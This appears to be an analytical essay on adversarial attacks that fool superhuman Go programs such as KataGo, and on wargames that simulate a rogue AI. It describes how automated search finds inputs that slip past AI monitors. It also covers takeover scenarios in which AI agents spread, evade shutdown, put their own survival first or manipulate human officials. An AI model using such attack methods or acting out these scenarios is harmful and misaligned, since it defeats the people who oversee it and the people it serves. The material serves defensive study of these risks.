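KataGo and similar programs used convolutional neural networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of this research, explains that a large ring of stones might not fit inside the area such a network can take in. A vision transformer processes the whole board at once, so it seemed less likely to have this problem.

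Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer. With 32,768 visits per move, it played at roughly the level of the best human players, or "just shy of superhuman" according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It lost 78% of games to a ring attacker trained against it. With less search, it even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. Convolutional networks therefore can't be the cause of the vulnerability, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better.

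The table shows how often the new attackers beat each protected program.

| Protected program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more practice | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
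| KataGo after nine rounds, against a new attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker's win rate against the KataGo from the arms race fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But none of the defences made KataGo as hard to fool as an ordinary person who has heard about the trap.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. They suggest training against a wide variety of opponents, or letting the program update itself while an attacker is still learning. KataGo gained support for transformers in 2026, but if self-play is the cause, changing the network alone won't solve the problem.

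*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture of strength and weakness in a program tested on seven problems from a book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. In each problem, the player must save a group of stones from capture. For one problem, the program found a valid answer that the book had missed. But its network misjudged some rare patterns, and the program got the right answer only because it also searched for a proof. Checking every possible reply this way is practical for a small part of the board, but not for a whole game.

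### What carries over to more general systems

The Go results are strong evidence that high average skill doesn't remove every blind spot. A Go program should be among the hardest AI systems to trick, because it is far better than people at its task, its opponent has few options each turn, and it has trained entirely against an opponent playing to win. Tseng and colleagues expect the problem to be harder in the open-ended settings where general systems work. They also note that language models and image classifiers already fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.

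There are also reasons to expect a general system to do better. KataGo has fixed weights and no memory of earlier games, so it can lose to the same trick a hundred times in a row. A person would be suspicious after the first few losses. A language model's weights are also fixed while it works, but an agent built on one can keep notes on a failure, read about the attack online or write a program to look for rings of stones.

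KataGo also can't refuse to play, ask for help or check its judgement with a different tool. When it searches, it predicts the opponent's replies as if the opponent were another copy of KataGo, and it can't consider why such a weak player keeps putting stones around one group. An agent that can reason about other people's aims might consider this and find the trap, although reasoning can also go wrong.

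Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Other training methods have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego, and may leave fewer such weaknesses. We therefore can't use the Go results to estimate how often a general system will fail. But they show that we shouldn't infer reliability in rare situations from excellent results in common ones. An absurd loss also doesn't show that a system is weak overall, a point Chilson and Schwitzgebel make about errors in general.

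### Why a hidden flaw is not a dependable weapon

The ring attack was very hard to discover, so it is weak evidence that people could defeat a dangerous AI by finding a simple trick just in time, as heroes often do in fiction. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to practise and analyse their games. Programmers had noticed that Go networks misjudged some ring-shaped groups, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this to win until an automated search found a way.

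Wang and colleagues also tried playing at random, playing around the edge of the board and copying KataGo's moves in mirror image, but these simple strategies almost always failed against the patched KataGo. The gift attack is even less obvious, since it depends on KataGo mishandling a rule that it had trained with from the start.

The automated search also needed conditions that a defender may not have. The researchers could play an enormous number of games against their own copy of KataGo and see immediately who had won. A company could similarly test whether an AI system will open a forged invoice. But it couldn't rehearse an attempt to seize a power grid millions of times, and a trick that worked in a simulation might fail against the real system. If the dangerous system had escaped and trained further, the company's copy might also be out of date.

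A trick may stop working once the opponent knows about it. KataGo needed only a little extra training to resist the original ring attacker. The researchers could then train a new attacker, but this took time and computing power that someone facing an attack in progress may not have. A known flaw could still be useful as one safeguard among several, particularly if the system has no chance to learn from its first failure.

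Attackers can use the same method against defensive AI systems. If a bank relies on AI to spot suspicious transfers, an attacker with a copy of the system can test millions of invented transfers on it, without alerting the bank, until it fails to flag some. Even a copy of a similar system might be enough, since attacks on KataGo also worked against other Go programs. A monitor with an excellent record on ordinary fraud may still miss a crude transfer designed to fool it.

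Before relying on such a monitor, the bank could search automatically for transfers that get past it. A second monitor of a different design might share the first one's weakness, as the Go program with a vision transformer shared KataGo's. A fixed limit on the size of transfers would still apply if both monitors missed the fraud.

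## What happens when people play the AI in wargames

The researchers who found KataGo's weaknesses could play against it as often as they liked. Nobody can practise against a superintelligence, so some analysts run wargames in which a person pretends to be one. The AI in the game can't plan better than the person playing it, and it acts at human speed and behaves like a human. This usually makes it too weak, but it can also be too strong, because whoever decides which of its moves succeed can be too generous.

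### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people take roles such as president or head of an AI company and discuss what they would do in an imagined situation. A facilitator describes the situation at the start of each round. The players negotiate and then choose their actions, sometimes in secret. The facilitator decides what the actions achieve, perhaps using dice, and describes how the world has changed. After the last round, the facilitator reveals any secrets, and the players discuss what happened.

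The facilitator's judgement matters most when a player tries something that nobody at the table can do. Suppose the AI player says the AI will break into a bank. The player doesn't write any code and there is no bank to attack, so the facilitator has to judge whether the AI would get in. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains that one facilitator can often make all these judgements in a tabletop exercise. Full-scale wargames, which can last more than a week and take a year to prepare, often need a separate group of adjudicators.

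Designers can represent the AI in several ways.

| Who or what represents the AI | What determines its moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One player | The player's own ideas | The plans are no better than the player's |
| A team or a crowd | Discussion or a vote | The members have more ideas but need time to agree |
| The facilitator | The facilitator's beliefs about AI | The same person makes the moves and judges them |
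| Fixed events | A script written in advance | The AI can't respond to what the players do |
| A language model | Its training and instructions | It has the abilities and habits of a present model |

### Playing a rogue AI

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, runs an exercise in which a person usually plays the AI. It follows the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. Others played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on.

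Dice determined the AI's values. Adler's roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of the good of humanity if it had to choose. Rolling dice stops the player from giving the AI their own ambitions. But someone still had to decide which values were possible and how likely each was, so the game can't show whether a real system would care about its survival. Adler also wrote, "I'm not actually a superintelligence", and thought his plans were probably all worse than a real one's.

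In one variant of the exercise, the US government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the designers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily when China was the competent and worried government instead. China had less computing power and less influence abroad than the United States, and it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't share its fears. It also had little time, because the game began about nine months before superintelligence.

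With only one game of each variant, the difference could be due to chance or to how well people played. But both games suggest that the result depended on which government took the danger seriously, which the designers had decided in advance. A report that "the AI won" would leave this out.

A single player also tends to treat millions of instances as if they shared one will, which makes the AI stronger than a population whose members disagree. The game with the worried China partly avoided this because AIs with different instructions often came into conflict, although the five largest groups controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. One person can play a few such groups, but not thousands of instances that misread messages and overwrite one another's work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

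The AIs in that game gained much of their power by advising people. Everyone important relied on AI advisers, which used disagreements between humans to advance their own goals. It is unclear whether advisers could do this so easily in reality. In the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's effect on people's opinions had faded five to ten months later. But those conversations were short, and the effects of a year of daily advice might last longer.

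### Half an hour of thought for three months

Each of Adler's rounds represented "a few months". If that means three months, one AI instance working nonstop at human speed would have about 2,190 hours to do what the player does in half an hour. The table shows how the gap grows as instances become faster and more numerous, using the earlier example's figure of 30 times human speed.

| Who is working | Hours of human-speed work in three months | Multiple of the player's half-hour |
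|---|---:|---:|
| A person working 40 hours a week | 520 | 1,040 |
| One instance at human speed | 2,190 | 4,380 |
| One instance at 30 times human speed | 65,700 | 131,400 |
| 1,000 instances at 30 times human speed | 65.7 million | 131.4 million |

The other players also have to fit three months into half an hour, and a real president would have thousands of staff. The short rounds weaken every side, but they weaken the AI most. The game gives the AI and the officials the same half-hour, but in three real months one AI instance at human speed could work about four times as many hours as an official, and an instance at 30 times human speed could work about 126 times as many.

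Spending 4,380 times as long on a plan doesn't make it 4,380 times better, and much of the work may have to wait for deliveries or replies. The player mainly loses detail. In half an hour, a player can say that the AI searches power companies' software for faults, but can't do the search. The facilitator then has to guess what months of searching would have found, and a generous guess could make the AI stronger than a real system would be.

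Taking turns removes another advantage of speed. If each side chooses its actions once per round and the facilitator resolves them together, the AI can't act a hundred times while the officials are arranging a meeting. A facilitator could give the AI extra turns but would have to decide how many.

### Exercises in which nobody plays the AI

Some designers avoid the problem by leaving out the AI player. In *Intelligence Rising*, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which advances must come before others. The game tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. A dice roll determines whether an advanced AI turns out to be safe. The teams build the AI but nobody plays it, so nobody has to invent superhuman plans for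 it. However, the game can't show how a hostile AI would respond to the teams' precautions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours in all. They report that races between the teams were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Cybersecurity was important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

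These findings come from what three senior facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an expert. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as mainly a teaching tool, intended in part to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They note that tabletop exercises often simplify problems that would need a full-scale wargame to model well. Because the designers built the game around a race, it is better evidence of how people behave in a race than of whether there will be one.

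An earlier version had hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants, who could try anything they had time for. The paper acknowledges that the results depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how the world works. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing to build a small city on Mars, but the facilitator had decided how fast technology advanced. To counter their own biases, the facilitators kept up with AI research and asked players to record any decisions they disagreed with.

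The research organisation RAND uses fixed events instead. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts.

In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

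The participants most wanted to know whether China or a rogue AI had attacked, because the best response to one ruled out the best response to the other. If China was responsible, they favoured rapid military mobilisation to stop it acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. They also looked for measures that would make sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres. But they had no plan for finding the compromised machines and shutting them down, and doubted the government could do it.

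Participants also asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's "motivations and psychology". This request is sensible if it leads to research on how such systems behave, but it could mislead officials who expect to find a human mind that they can frighten or bargain with. The exercise couldn't correct that expectation, because the agents had no player who could respond to threats or offers.

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so widely. But the agents were already everywhere in the script, so this judgement isn't evidence that a real system could spread that far, which is the hardest part of the takeover.

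Leaving out the AI player matters less when the threat comes from people. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second round, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on what the developer told them about its model. The AI in this scenario needed no aims or plans, so the designers didn't have to guess how a superintelligence would think.

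### Giving the AI's side more help

If one player is too weak, several could play the AI together. In an early test of *The Endgame* with about 40 players, three people played the AI, and some players weren't sure whether this team represented a superintelligence or human criminals misusing a powerful model. Adding people to the team doesn't help much if they haven't agreed on what they represent.

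Another suggestion is to let an online audience play the AI. It would take 4,380 people to supply 2,190 hours of thought in half an hour, and they could hardly build on one another's ideas because they would all be thinking at the same time. A crowd also needs some way to recognise its best idea. In 1999 more than 50,000 people, advised by several young experts, voted on moves in an internet chess game against Garry Kasparov. They played well but lost after four months.

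The facilitator could instead give the AI player extra information, such as the other teams' secret plans, which can let a mediocre strategist play like a brilliant one. But giving the player those plans assumes that the AI would have discovered them and understood them correctly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered a lot of information and still spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist.

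The facilitator or the group can also just declare that the AI succeeds. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which the players shut down a rogue AI internationally and unplugged all the servers. This took several months, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone, through hacking, manipulation or "something we'd never even think of", and they counted the game as a loss.

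The players didn't play out the AI's recovery. They would have had to say which computers could still run it, how fast it could think on them and how it would get more chips after people had unplugged its servers. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have opposed it. The loss therefore shows what a group of experts believed about superintelligence, but the game didn't test that belief. The players may still have been right, since the AI could have had a move that nobody at the table thought of.

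### Language models as players

A language model seems a natural choice to play the AI, although a present model can't show what a far more capable one would plan. Unlike a human player, it is already software. At 100 tokens a second it could write about 135,000 words in a half-hour round, and designers could run many instances at once. However, its choices may reflect its training in ways the designers don't notice.

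*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in the same wargame, although the models played human officials rather than a rogue AI. A crisis breaks out between the United States and China near Taiwan, and a team of advisers tells the US president how to respond, choosing from 21 actions over two rounds. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams.

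GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played separate games, and in each game a single model wrote the discussion for all six team members. Lamparth and colleagues told the models to imitate human players and gave each simulated player a background drawn from the records of the first 107 experts. They ran 80 games for each set-up.

The models' choices were much closer to the experts' than random choices would have been. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models were less like the experts. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often chose to let a new AI weapon select targets automatically.

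Small changes to the set-up also affected the models' decisions. The president had told the teams to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese ships more often when it received these priorities than when Lamparth and colleagues left them out. How aggressively a model played also depended on whether it wrote out the team's discussion or went straight to its decision.

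The simulated discussions were poor, with players hardly disagreeing, and Lamparth and colleagues describe their "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams did. A designer who used such a model to play many AI factions might see them co-operate smoothly and wrongly conclude that real instances would too.

These models are long out of date, and newer ones may imitate people better. But the designers of a wargame would still need to measure a model's tendencies before letting it play the AI. A model told to act as a rogue superintelligence might also copy the many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and the players would then be facing a fictional character again.

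### What players learn about people

The best evidence for role-play comes from games about human conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict the decisions made in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they just imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted were much more accurate.

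This probably works because the players are human, like the people they portray. Someone playing a minister can feel embarrassed, distrust an ally or run out of time, as a real minister might. The research therefore supports having people play the human roles in an AI wargame, but it gives no reason to think that someone playing a superintelligence will predict its behaviour, and there is no real case to compare the performance with.

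Wargames are most useful for finding out what people haven't prepared. If nobody in the room knows who can order a data centre to shut down, that is a problem however likely the scenario is. The officials in Europe could agree in advance on a threshold for declaring a crisis, then rerun the exercise to see whether having one saves time.

Games can also reveal consequences that a single author would miss. In the *AI 2027* game with the worried China, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan even more important, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. In the same game, American companies tested their AI for flagrant misconduct, so they missed its desire for power, which it pursued without breaking certain ethical rules. A company could check whether its real tests have the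 same gap.

### Why the AI's win rate means little

How often the AI wins is not a reliable estimate of the danger, because the win rate depends on the odds the facilitator sets. Suppose that a takeover requires four steps and the facilitator rolls dice for each. If the facilitator gives each step an 80% chance of success, the AI will win about 41% of games. At 50%, it will win about 6%, even if the same players make the same moves.

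Running the game 43 times wouldn't solve this, because the same assumption would affect every game. The results also depend on the skill of players who have only half an hour to think. Avin and colleagues mention experiments in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they had to play, so someone playing the AI may sincerely overrate its chances.

For some steps, designers could replace the facilitator's guess with a measurement. They could run real agents on a simulated company network, like the one the UK AI Security Institute uses, and apply the agents' success rate to the game's hacking step. That rate would hold only for today's agents and similar networks. To prepare for stronger systems, designers could repeat the exercise at several success rates, including 100%, and see which of the officials' plans still work.
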